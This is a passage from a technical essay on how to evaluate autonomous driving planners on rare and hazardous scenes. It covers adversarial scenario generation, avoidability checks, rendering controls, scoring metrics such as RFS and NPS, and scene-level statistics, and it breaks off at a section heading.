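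An agent may also fail to react because it never detected the hazard. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, checked for this in NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop crash test. They counted a vehicle as detected if the agent found it in at least half of the frames where it was between 5 and 35 metres away. By this measure, DiffusionDrive, a camera-based agent, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so most of its failures in these tests were in planning.

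### Editing another road user's motion

Another way to make a pair is to change how one road user moves. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (November 2026) does this with five-second scenes called seeds, which contain the paths of all road users but no images. This avoids image flaws, but the scenes can only test planners that work from positions.

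Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on motion over time. In the braking scenario, for example, the car ahead must brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene. The braking must also lead to a collision if the tested car continues as it did in the seed. An optimiser then looks for the smallest change to the seed that meets these conditions.

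The optimiser first finds an attack against a tested car that hasn't reacted, then finds a safe response. It also lets each condition move only one vehicle. Without this second restriction, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the tested car safe was to move the attacker out of its way.

The researchers ran three planners on 100 edited traffic scenes from the nuScenes and CommonRoad collections, and on the unedited seed scene for each. A planner fails if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Brackets show 95% intervals, and some differences are a point off because of rounding.

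| Scenes | Planner | Fails on seeds | Fails on edited scenes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | +5 [+2, +10] |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | +15 [+9, +21] |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | +10 [+3, +18] |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | +15 [+5, +25] |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% | +7 [+2, +12] |

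None of the failures on the seeds involved the road user who became the attacker, so the edits convincingly explain the increase. On nuScenes, Flow Planner's gap is about 10 points larger than Diffusion Planner's. The CommonRoad comparison is less reliable because the tested car's path in those seeds is Diffusion Planner's own plan. The researchers discarded scenes where that plan collided or left the road, which made up 37% of the full set, and this inflates Diffusion Planner's standard score.

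Results for a single scenario type can come from very few scenes. Diffusion Planner failed 50 points more often on the edited turning scenes from nuScenes, but there were only four, and the interval is [0, +100]. On eleven crossing scenes, the difference was +20 [−2, +57]. These samples are too small to show that turning or crossing is harder for this planner than a cut-in, where the difference was +2 [0, +7].

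### How severe the hazard is

The same study shows how much the gap depends on the severity of the edit. In the standard nuScenes braking scenarios, the tested car needed to brake at a median of only 0.5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. In the study's harder version, where the car ahead brakes to a stop, the median rose to 2 metres per second squared.

| Braking cases | Planner | Fails, mild version | Fails, hard version | Difference in points |
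|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 from nuScenes | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | +29 [+18, +38] |
| 64 from nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | +3 [0, +6] |
| 82 from CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | +43 [+32, +52] |
| 82 from CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | +20 [+11, +29] |

These differences are between two edits of the same case, not between ordinary and hazardous driving. The planners' failure rates differ more as the hazard gets worse. On the 64 nuScenes cases, Flow Planner's failure rate is 5 points higher than Diffusion Planner's in the mild version and 31 points higher in the hard one. An evaluator who used only mild hazards could conclude that the two are nearly equally robust. Reports should therefore state how much braking each set of scenes requires, and preferably give results for more than one level of braking.

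### Checking that the crash was avoidable

The temporal-logic study defines a scene as avoidable if the tested car has at least one safe path under these conditions:

- The car continues as in the seed until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable.
- After that, it stays within set limits on acceleration and steering.
- It remains on the road and touches nobody, unless another vehicle hits it from behind.

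The optimiser can find such a path because it is given the attacker's future motion, which a real driver doesn't have. The researchers therefore added a check that doesn't use this information, in which the car brakes in its lane once the 0.6 seconds are over. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid braking and cut-in scenarios from the main experiment, and none required braking harder than 2 metres per second squared. The check assumes that the car is where the seed puts it when the attack begins. In a closed-loop test, the planner has been driving since the start of the scene, so by then its car may be faster or closer to the attacker than in the seed.

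The assumed reaction time also matters. Seyam and colleagues allow one second, after which the escape path must clear the attacker by four metres, and they rejected 15% of their attacks as unavoidable. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds, so some scenes that pass with the shorter delay would fail with the longer one.

Xu, Li and colleagues use a very different rule in *Challenger*. They make another vehicle drive aggressively near the tested car, and keep the scene only if the car could still safely follow its original recorded path. Every scene can therefore be solved by following that path, so an agent that did this and ignored other traffic would pass them all. The same agent would fail in ExceptionDrive whenever the hazard lay on the recorded path.

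Experiments by Seyam and colleagues suggest that this difference matters in practice. They trained DiffusionDrive further on 50 scenes made by Challenger's method, with the recorded path as the correct answer. Its collision rate fell from 1.67% to 0.63% on Challenger but rose from 37.5% to 38.8% on NeuroNCAP, where it often has to get out of the way. Evaluators should check whether any agent in a comparison has trained on scenes from the same generator.

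### Controls for the editing itself

If the edited scene is a generated video and the source is a real recording, the agent's score may change because of the video quality alone. The standard control is a re-rendered copy, which the same generator makes from the original scene without adding a hazard. Subtracting in two steps then separates the effects:

$$\underbrace{H - S}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{(R - S)}_{\text{rendering}} + \underbrace{(H - R)}_{\text{hazard}},$$

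where $S$ is the agent's score on the recording, $R$ its score on the re-rendered copy and $H$ its score on the version with the hazard.

In *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this control with the agent Epona. Xu, Li and colleagues ran it with four other agents. The table gives the average collision rates.

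| Agent | Recording | Re-rendered | With hazard | Due to rendering | Due to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 0.35% | 0.59% | 2.89% | +0.24 | +2.30 |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | +0.03 | +3.63 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | +0.11 | +6.68 |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% | +0.05 | +0.87 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% | +0.06 | +1.51 |

Rendering accounts for less than a tenth of the rise in each agent's collision rate, but it can still change how the agents rank. Relative to the recordings, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rises by a factor of 16.9 and UniAD's by 13.6, so UniAD looks more robust. Relative to the re-rendered copies, the factors are 10.3 for DiffusionDrive and 12.3 for UniAD, and the order reverses. The reversal rests on very little data, since DiffusionDrive's two baseline rates amount to about 6 and 10 colliding frames out of 6,019.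 In percentage points, UniAD's collision rate rises more with either baseline.

Both comparisons pair their scenes imperfectly. Xu, Li and colleagues have 156 hazard scenes but only 150 re-rendered scenes, so some source scenes must appear more than once among the hazards. A stricter comparison would count each source scene once for every hazard scene made from it. Zhan and colleagues insert their edited segments into longer sequences, so Epona's 2.89% includes stretches with no added hazard and probably understates the effect in the edited segments.

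A re-rendered copy doesn't control for the presence of an added object, so the evaluator also needs a harmless insertion, such as a parked car well behind the kerb, made with the same editor and at a similar size in the image. The closest published result is from another test by Zhan and colleagues, who changed only the appearance of the vehicle ahead, not its motion. Epona's collision rate was 0.75%, compared with 0.59% on the plain re-rendered copy. A strange-looking car seems to matter much less than one that cuts in or appears in the lane, although changing an object isn't the same as adding one.

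A harmless insertion would also reveal agents that brake for anything unusual. In ExceptionDrive, a car that never moved would have a nearly perfect Unsafe Rate, and an agent that stopped whenever an image looked odd would have an excellent one. But that agent would also stop for the parked car, so the difference between its reactions to the hazard and to the parked car would be close to zero.

### Scenes aimed at one agent's weaknesses

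Some generators design hazards for a particular agent. Seyam and colleagues (October 2026) copy an agent's planning component and feed the copy the positions of other road users instead of images. They can then calculate how to change another vehicle's steering and acceleration to make a collision with the agent more likely, without rendering a video at every step. They kept 50 scenes for each of two agents. The original SparseDrive agent collided with the attacking vehicle in 32 of its 50 scenes, and the original DiffusionDrive agent did so in 26 of its 50.

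The scenes are meant for training and would make an unfair test because they differ by agent. The attacks on DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also include head-on approaches and sudden braking. Training results confirm that the two agents have partly different weaknesses. DiffusionDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after training on its own scenes, but only to 30.8% after training on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive's rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% with its own scenes and to 15.7% with DiffusionDrive's.

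Xu, Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly by running three other agents on only the scenes in which one agent had collided. The other agents collided in 44.7% to 85.1% of these scenes, so many of the hazards are hard for several agents. But the agent used to select the scenes has a 100% failure rate because of how they were chosen, which puts it at a disadvantage of 15 to 55 percentage points.

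If evaluators want to use aimed scenes, they can aim them at an agent outside the comparison, or aim the same number at each agent and publish all the results. In this invented example, the choice of scenes decides the winner:

| | Scenes aimed at A | Scenes aimed at B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B fails | 45% | 60% | 52.5% |

Even the combined set may favour one agent, because the generator may be better at finding one agent's weaknesses than the other's.

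### Pairs in closed-loop tests

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) adds hazards to scenes that the agent then drives through. It reconstructs recorded nuScenes clips in 3D, generates an object from a text description, and uses a vision-language model to plan the object's path. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, modelled on the Euro NCAP crash tests for new cars.

The four agents collide in 85.0% to 87.6% of the scenarios (the table prints these as fractions under a percent sign). The best and worst agents differ by about 8 scenarios out of 300, and all 300 come from only 47 clips, so the collision rates are almost no evidence of which agent is better. The agents differ more on the benchmark's own score, which also depends on the speed of the crash and what the car hits. VAD scores 39.4 out of 100 and SparseDrive scores 26.0.

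With rates this close to 100%, it is also unclear whether a good driver could have avoided these crashes. Testing a simple braking response, like the one in the temporal-logic study, would help to show this. To measure the effect of the hazards, the evaluators would also need the agents' closed-loop results on the same 47 clips with nothing added. Li, Wang and colleagues did compare real and simulated images in an open-loop test, where UniAD's error at three seconds was 1.16 metres on the originals and 1.22 on the simulated versions. The small difference is reassuring about the images along the recorded path, but in a closed-loop test the car can leave that path, where the reconstruction tends to be blurrier.

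*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds people and vehicles to nuPlan scenes and lets a vision-language model control them. It places each of more than 50 scenario types in three to five different scenes, so a result depends less on one street. For the scenarios that mainly test collisions, it generates the added road users' movements in advance and replays them for every planner. This makes the comparison between planners fair, but the added road users can't react to the car, so a pedestrian won't step back if the car fails to stop.

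In these collision tests, PDM-Closed scores 0.644 out of 1 and PlanTF scores 0.380, whereas PlanTF scores higher than PDM-Closed on Test14-hard with replayed traffic. The two benchmarks differ in scoring and traffic, but also in how their test cases were selected. Gu and colleagues designed their hazards by hand and didn't use PDM-Closed's failures to choose them.

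## Score both sets by the same valid measure

A gap in scores between the two sets can come from the measure instead of the agents. Displacement error works fairly well on an empty straight road, where nearly every good plan stays in lane at about the same speed. Near a hazard, a good driver may be able to slow down, stop or go round it, and displacement error penalises every choice except the recorded one.

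Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, with a parked van 20 metres ahead of its front bumper. The recorded driver keeps that speed and passes the van on the left, so the car is 0.5 metres to the left after one second, 2 metres after two and 2.5 metres after three. One agent plans to brake at 2 metres per second squared, which would stop the car 4 metres behind the van. Another plans to drive straight on and would hit the van after 2.5 seconds.

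| | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s | Error at 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the van | 1.12 m | 4.47 m | 9.34 m | 4.98 m |
| Hits the van | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 2.50 m | 1.67 m |

The crash has a third of the error of the safe stop. A collision check would catch the crash only if the recording has a labelled box for the van. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which is hard to label with a box.

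### The Waymo Rater Feedback Score

To allow for several good choices, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three paths at one critical moment in each scene. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more for combined faults.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) then measures how close the agent's plan comes to the rated paths. Let $s_j$ be the raters' score for path $j$. At time $t$, the plan is $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ metres from that path along the road and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ metres across it, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. Then

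$$q_j(t) = \max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right), \qquad r(t) = \max_j\; s_j \times 0.1^{\max(q_j(t)-1,\,0)},$$

$$\text{RFS} = \max\!\left(\frac{r(3)+r(5)}{2},\; 4\right).$$

A plan within the tolerances gets the path's full score, and a plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink to half these values at low speed.

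In the van example, raters might give 10 to passing and 8 to stopping, with one point off for needless braking and one for lost progress. The agent that stops then scores 8. But if none of the three rated paths includes a stop, the same plan gets the minimum of 4. A plan that hits the van can score higher, because the formula uses only the positions at three and five seconds. If the recorded driver is back within 1.5 metres of the original line at five seconds, a plan straight through the van gets almost nothing at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of about 5.

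Xu and colleagues validated RFS with examples and four versions of one model. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added fine-tuning on long-tail scenes, more cameras and sampling of several plans. This shows that RFS rises with changes they expected to help, which is weaker evidence of its validity than a comparison with new human judgements.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, made that comparison on 151 of the Waymo scenes. People judged whether each plan added a danger that the recorded path didn't have. Among the plans with the highest RFS, 40% still did. Displacement error tracked these judgements somewhat better within one planner's results, but it could mislead between planners:

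| Planner | Average error over 5 s | Plans with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

Poutine has the lowest error and the most dangerous plans. The annotators had to mark every plausible threat, including possible future ones, so the percentages aren't crash rates. The most consistent annotators were also researchers on the project.

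Some agents rank very differently by RFS than by displacement error. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between the two measures across 19 leaderboard entries. WayNet has one of the lowest errors, at 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM has a fairly high error and an RFS near the top. Training can explain part of such a difference. Poutine's developers used RFS as the training reward, while AutoVLA's used displacement error, so the gap between their RFS scores of 7.99 and 7.56 partly reflects which agent was trained for this test. Differences at the top are now small. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 for its own system and 8.079 for the next best published one.

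### The multi-manoeuvre score of KITScenes LongTail

Wagner and colleagues also compare each plan with three reference paths, but the score depends on the type of path. A plan scores 10 for a path like the expert's, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road without a crash, and 0 for a crash. Plans in the first three categories lose a point if they are much jerkier than the reference and another if they are much more winding.

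Let $M$ be the value of the most similar reference path after these deductions, $s$ the similarity to it from 0 to 1, and $P$ the number of points deducted. For a plan that continues from the car's current motion, the score is

$$\text{MMS} = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } M \le 1 \text{ and } s \ge 0.4,\\ \max(sM,\; 3.5 - P) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A plan that doesn't continue from that motion gets 0.

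A plan that resembles none of the three references scores 3.5 before deductions. Stopping behind the van would usually be such a plan. Hitting the van scores 0 if one of the references is a crash into it. Otherwise, hitting the van scores at least as high as stopping safely.

The evidence for the multi-manoeuvre score concerns closed-loop driving, not human judgement. Wagner and colleagues recorded one agent, SimLingo, in Bench2Drive scenarios and compared its open-loop and closed-loop results. The correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.59 for the multi-manoeuvre score and −0.45 for displacement error, which should correlate negatively. The multi-manoeuvre score therefore had the stronger correlation, but a test of one agent can't show that it ranks different agents correctly.

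On KITScenes LongTail, the two measures mostly agree. Across the 13 models that Wagner and colleagues tested, the rank correlation is 0.94 (counting low error as good). These six include the largest disagreements:

| Agent | Multi-manoeuvre score | Rank | Displacement error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 1 | 2.51 m | 1 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 3 | 3.85 m | 4 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 6 | 3.70 m | 3 |
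| UniAD | 3.29 | 10 | 10.90 m | 10 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 11 | 22.12 m | 13 |
| Epona | 2.74 | 12 | 17.67 m | 11 |

AutoVLA's average error is twice UniAD's, but their multi-manoeuvre scores are almost equal because even a very bad plan can lower that score by at most 10 points.

The practical maximum is well below 10. When Wagner and colleagues converted the expert's driving into simple steering and acceleration commands and ran those through a model of the car, the resulting paths scored only 5.93. Alpamayo 2's score of 5.06 is 0.87 lower than that, so it is better than it looks when compared with 10.

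### nuReasoning's planning score

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, use rules instead of rated paths. Their dataset has 20,000 long-tail clips, and the score for each five-second plan is

$$\text{NPS} = s_{\text{NC}}\, s_{\text{DA}}\,(0.3\, s_{\text{EP}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{Comf}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{HL}}).$$

The first two terms are safety gates. $s_{\text{NC}}$ is 0 if the plan causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a cone, and 1 otherwise. $s_{\text{DA}}$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. Progress, $s_{\text{EP}}$, is the distance covered along the route as a share of the recorded driver's, up to 1. Comfort is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits and 0 if they don't. Likeness to the human driver, $s_{\text{HL}}$, depends on the distance $f$ between the two endpoints. It is 1 up to 1 metre,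 0 from 8 metres, and in between

$$s_{\text{HL}} = 1 - u^2(3-2u), \qquad u = \frac{f-1}{7}.$$

After five seconds, the driver who passed the van has covered 40 metres and the agent that stopped has covered 16, so the agent's progress is 0.4. Its human-likeness is 0 and its comfort is presumably 1, so it scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.32, or 32 out of 100. The agent that hits the van scores 0. The safe stop correctly ranks above the collision, but it loses about two thirds of the marks, mostly because half the weight depends on one recorded endpoint. Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the human-likeness term isn't an independent human judgement.

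| Agent | NPS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| nuVLA, trained with reasoning labels | 73.1 | 1.56 m |
| nuVLA, trained on paths only | 65.0 | 1.94 m |
| AutoVLA | 59.1 | 2.06 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 57.9 | 1.93 m |
| UniAD | 55.7 | 2.05 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, not trained on this dataset | 50.5 | 2.93 m |

The same agents rank first and last on both measures. In between, AutoVLA has a slightly larger error than DiffusionDrive and UniAD but a higher planning score.

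Rules of this kind can penalise driving that people consider reasonable. One example is EPDMS, NAVSIM's extended score, which also multiplies safety penalties by a weighted average (*DriveCritic*, 2025). In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people to review human driving that scored badly under these rules. The reviewers judged about 85% of 33,577 two-second samples to be reasonable in context. For example, a driver who crosses a lane marking to get round an obstacle breaks the lane-keeping rule but drives sensibly.

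On a test set of 1,083 samples, the rule-based metric EPDMS scored a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one in only 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Sun, Xie and colleagues chose cases that the rules score inaccurately, so EPDMS would probably do much better on ordinary driving. A rule-based score can therefore be adequate for the standard set but nearly useless for some corner cases.

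### The same measure on both sets

Both sets need the same measure, planning horizon, agent inputs and rule for choosing frames. The easiest mistake is to score the standard set by displacement error and the corner cases by a more lenient measure, because only the corner cases have rated paths.

The invented example below shows failure rates under two measures. Under the strict measure, a plan fails if it is far from the recorded path. Under the lenient one, a plan passes if it is close to any of several good paths.

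| | Standard, strict | Standard, lenient | Corner case, strict | Corner case, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 8% | 30% | 20% |
| Agent B | 20% | 9% | 45% | 22% |

With the lenient measure on both sets, the gaps are 12 and 13 points, so the agents are about equally robust. With the strict measure on the standard set and the lenient one on the corner cases, A's gap is 10 points and B's is 2. B looks far more robust only because the strict measure counts its safe alternatives as failures on standard scenes, while the lenient one counts them as successes on corner cases. Having raters also score paths for a sample of standard scenes would fix this.

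Readers could easily make this mistake with Huang, Liu and colleagues' results. A version of nuVLA trained on NAVSIM scores 81.95 on NAVSIM and 52.63 on nuReasoning. The 29-point drop means little because the first number is NAVSIM's score and the second is NPS, a different measure. The version trained on nuReasoning with reasoning labels scores 72.73 on NAVSIM and 73.09 on nuReasoning. The four numbers show only that each version beats the other on the dataset it was trained on.

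Scores with the same name can be computed differently. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), published EPDMS results come from two versions of the code. The corrected version consistently ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one. Human drivers probably break rules more often near hazards, so scoring one set with the old code and the other with the corrected code would change the gap between the sets. RFS also has variants. *NTR* (2026) describes one that uses the closest rated path instead of the one that gives the highest score.

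A longer horizon also increases errors. If an agent misjudges acceleration by a constant amount, its position error grows with the square of time, so it is 2.8 times as large after five seconds as after three. UniAD's error rises from 0.69 metres on nuScenes, which has a three-second horizon, to 10.90 metres on KITScenes LongTail, which has a five-second horizon. Part of that rise may come from the longer horizon rather than from unusual events.

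The choice of frames matters because Waymo scores one critical moment per scene, while nuScenes scores include long stretches of steady driving. Waymo's labellers chose moments when the car had already begun to react. An agent that receives the car's recent motion can detect, for example, that the driver has started to brake, which reveals part of the answer. A comparable standard set would use moments when a driver starts to brake for a traffic light or begins an ordinary lane change, and would give the agent the same motion history.

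### Agents that stop for everything

Many measures barely punish an agent that also brakes for harmless things on ordinary roads. NAVSIM's original score, as Wang and colleagues give it, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12},$$

where the terms stand for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. A car that makes no progress but breaks no other rule still gets 7/12, or 58 out of 100.

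Suppose agent A brakes in time for 80% of hazards and brakes needlessly in 2% of ordinary scenes. Agent B brakes in time for 90% of hazards but brakes needlessly in 30% of ordinary scenes. Neither crashes in the ordinary scenes. If only crashes count as failures there, both agents score 100% on ordinary scenes. The gap between ordinary and hazard scores is then 20 points for A and 10 for B, so B looks more robust.

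Needless braking must count as a failure, but counting it makes the gap alone even more misleading. A's gap falls to 18 points and B's to −20, because B now does worse on ordinary roads than near hazards. Evaluators should therefore report the rate of needless braking next to the gap. They can also subtract that rate from the share of hazards for which the agent brakes in time, which gives 78 points for A and 60 for B. By this measure, A is better at telling hazards from ordinary scenes.

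Needless braking has to be defined before the test. One option is to count braking harder than 2 metres per second squared as needless when the recorded driver keeps a steady speed and the lane ahead stays clear for the whole horizon. Waymo's raters already deduct a point for needless braking, but an open-loop test doesn't simulate the consequences of stopping.

### What closed-loop tests add

In the van example, an open-loop test doesn't show what the agent would do after stopping. In a closed-loop test, the agent has to pull out from behind the van or run out of time, so we can tell a cautious agent from one that gets stuck.

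*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists other reasons the two kinds of test disagree. Other road users can react in a closed-loop test, and the result also depends on the simulator and on the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking. The survey recommends supporting any strong claim with both a test on real recordings and a reactive closed-loop test.

How well open-loop rankings predict closed-loop rankings depends on the measure. In the seven pairs of results that Wang and colleagues print, displacement error has a rank correlation of −0.14 with the closed-loop driving score, weaker than the −0.36 stated in their text. NAVSIM's score has a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight agents, but much of that correlation comes from including the weaker agents. Among the five agents with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.60, and repeated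 closed-loop runs of one agent can differ by about 5 points.

SafeDrive shows the largest disagreement, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving and penalties for slowness, but their own data make that doubtful. Two of the agents that overtake SafeDrive in the Bench2Drive ranking made less progress than it did on NAVSIM, and the version of the driving score that Wang and colleagues use reports slow driving separately. Hydra-NeXt, another of the eight agents, scores 73.9 with this version and 65.9 with the one that penalises slow driving.

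Closed-loop scores also need to be broken down into route completion and infractions. In the individual traffic scenarios of *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, MTR+MPC and Diffusion Planner have similar scores, 30.4 and 29.8. MTR+MPC completes 69% of its routes on average and Diffusion Planner 55%, but MTR+MPC commits more infractions. The ranking also depends on test length. TF++ leads in the short scenarios with 55.9 to PlanT 2.0's 53.0, but on whole routes PlanT 2.0 scores 75.1 and TF++ 53.6. If the corner cases are short scenarios and the standard set consists of long routes, part of each agent's gap between the two sets comes from the difference in length.

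None of these studies tests whether the performance gap between ordinary and hazardous scenes is the same in open-loop and closed-loop driving. Agents can keep the same ranking on both sets while the sizes of their gaps change. Evaluators who rely on open-loop gaps should therefore rerun a random sample of scenes from each set in a simulator, using the same traffic model and time limit for both.

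## Decide how many scenes and frames are needed

A test on 5,000 frames from 125 scenes can contain less information than a test on 500 frames from 500 scenes. The frames of one scene show the same street, weather and traffic, and in nuScenes they are half a second apart. Each plan covers three seconds, so two consecutive plans share five of the six recorded positions they are scored against. If an agent plans a path through a parked lorry, it will probably do so again half a second later, and the evaluator will count several collisions for one mistake.

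### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the frames of a scene are. It is the share of the total variance in frame scores that comes from differences between scenes. At $\rho = 0$, two frames of one scene are no more alike than frames of different scenes. At $\rho = 1$, all frames of a scene have the same score. For $N$ frames in scenes of $m$ frames each, the design effect and the effective sample size are

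$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\text{deff}} .$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would carry as much information as the actual frames. If the scenes differ in length, $m$ becomes $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of frames in scene $i$.

The 5,119 scored frames of the nuScenes validation set come from 150 scenes, or about 34 per scene. They are equivalent to about 1,190 independent frames if the within-scene correlation $\rho$ is 0.1, about 290 if it is 0.5, and 150 if it is 1. LT-nuScenes, with 189 scored frames from 16 scenes, would be equivalent to at most 30 independent frames if $\rho$ is 0.5.

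Scoring more frames per scene soon adds little. At $\rho = 0.5$, scoring five frames instead of one lowers the variance of a scene's average by 40%, and scoring forty lowers it by 49%. An evaluator with time for more tests should therefore add scenes rather than frames.

Evaluators can estimate $\rho$ from their own results. With $B$ for $m$ times the variance of the scene averages, and $W$ for the average variance within scenes,

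$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W} .$$

In a comparison of two agents, this formula should use the difference between their scores at each frame. A scene that is hard for both then adds little to $\rho$, because subtracting the scores removes most of the effect of its difficulty.

Scenes may not be independent either. According to Liu and colleagues, the 12,146 samples in NAVSIM's navtest come from only 136 driving logs, or about 89 per log. Even a correlation of 0.1 within logs would make them equivalent to only about 1,240 independent samples. Evaluators should group frames by the largest unit they share, such as the drive, or the source clip if a generator made several test scenes from it.

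### Intervals from whole scenes

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends analysing the differences between two models on the same questions, and clustering the standard errors when questions come in related groups. The same method works for driving agents. Let $d_{ij}$ be agent A's score minus agent B's at frame $j$ of scene $i$, and $\bar d$ the average over all frames. The clustered standard error is

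$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\sum_j (d_{ij} - \bar d)\Big)^2} .$$

The inner sum adds up a scene's deviations before squaring them, so errors that agree within a scene count in full.

The bootstrap over scenes gives an interval for the difference of gaps without a formula for its standard error:

1. Draw as many scenes from the corner-case set as it contains, with replacement, so that some scenes appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the frames of each drawn scene, for both agents.
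2. Do the same with the standard set. If the scenes come in pairs, draw whole pairs instead.
3. Calculate the difference of gaps from the drawn scenes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Two agents drive five scenes, with these differences in displacement error:

| Scene | Frames | A's error minus B's |
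|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −0.60 m |
| 2 | 9 | −0.10 m |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +0.10 m |
| 5 | 12 | −0.20 m |

The average difference over the 102 frames is −0.18 metres. Suppose the differences also vary within each scene, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If we treat the frames as independent, the 95% interval is −0.25 to −0.11, and A looks clearly better. If we treat the five scenes as the units, the average is −0.16 and the interval is −0.50 to +0.18. Almost all of A's lead comes from scene 1.

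The second interval uses the $t$ distribution, which accounts for the small number of scenes. A percentile bootstrap doesn't, so with five scenes its interval would be about 37% too narrow. With one scene, every bootstrap draw is the same and the interval has zero width.

### TOKEN's long-tail set

*Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests TOKEN, an agent built on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, on rare events in nuScenes. It compares TOKEN with PARA-Drive, the camera-based agent that supplies TOKEN's perception, and with Agent-Driver, a planner built on GPT-3.5. All three agents are old by now, but the paper is one of the few that list every scene and frame in their long-tail set, so readers can check how much evidence the set contains.

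The table shows displacement errors in metres, averaged over all six half-second steps. The last row weights each class by its frames.

| | Scenes | Frames | PARA-Drive | Agent-Driver | TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point turn | 1 | 25 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| Setting off after a full stop | 8 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 5 | 102 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
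| All three | 14 | 167 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Tian and colleagues also report an error of 0.78 metres for TOKEN on the whole long-tail set. They probably pooled these three classes and left out a fourth, a construction site with 15 frames from one scene. Including it would have lowered the average to 0.77 metres.

The 167 frames have an effective sample size of only about 8 independent frames if results within each scene are perfectly correlated, and about 16 if the correlation is 0.5. The estimate of 8 is lower than the number of scenes because the three longest scenes contribute more than half of the frames.

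The collision rates depend on even smaller counts. Each plan has six waypoints, so the 25 plans for the three-point turn have 150. PARA-Drive's collision rate of 5.33% fits 8 collisions, and TOKEN's 4.00% fits 6. At the construction site, which has 90 waypoints, their rates of 6.70% and 2.22% fit 6 and 2 collisions. I inferred these counts because Tian and colleagues give only percentages, and a few of their other rates fit no whole number of waypoints. If the counts are right, the 67% reduction in collisions that they report for construction zones is a difference of four waypoints in one scene.

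### Checking the comparison with Agent-Driver

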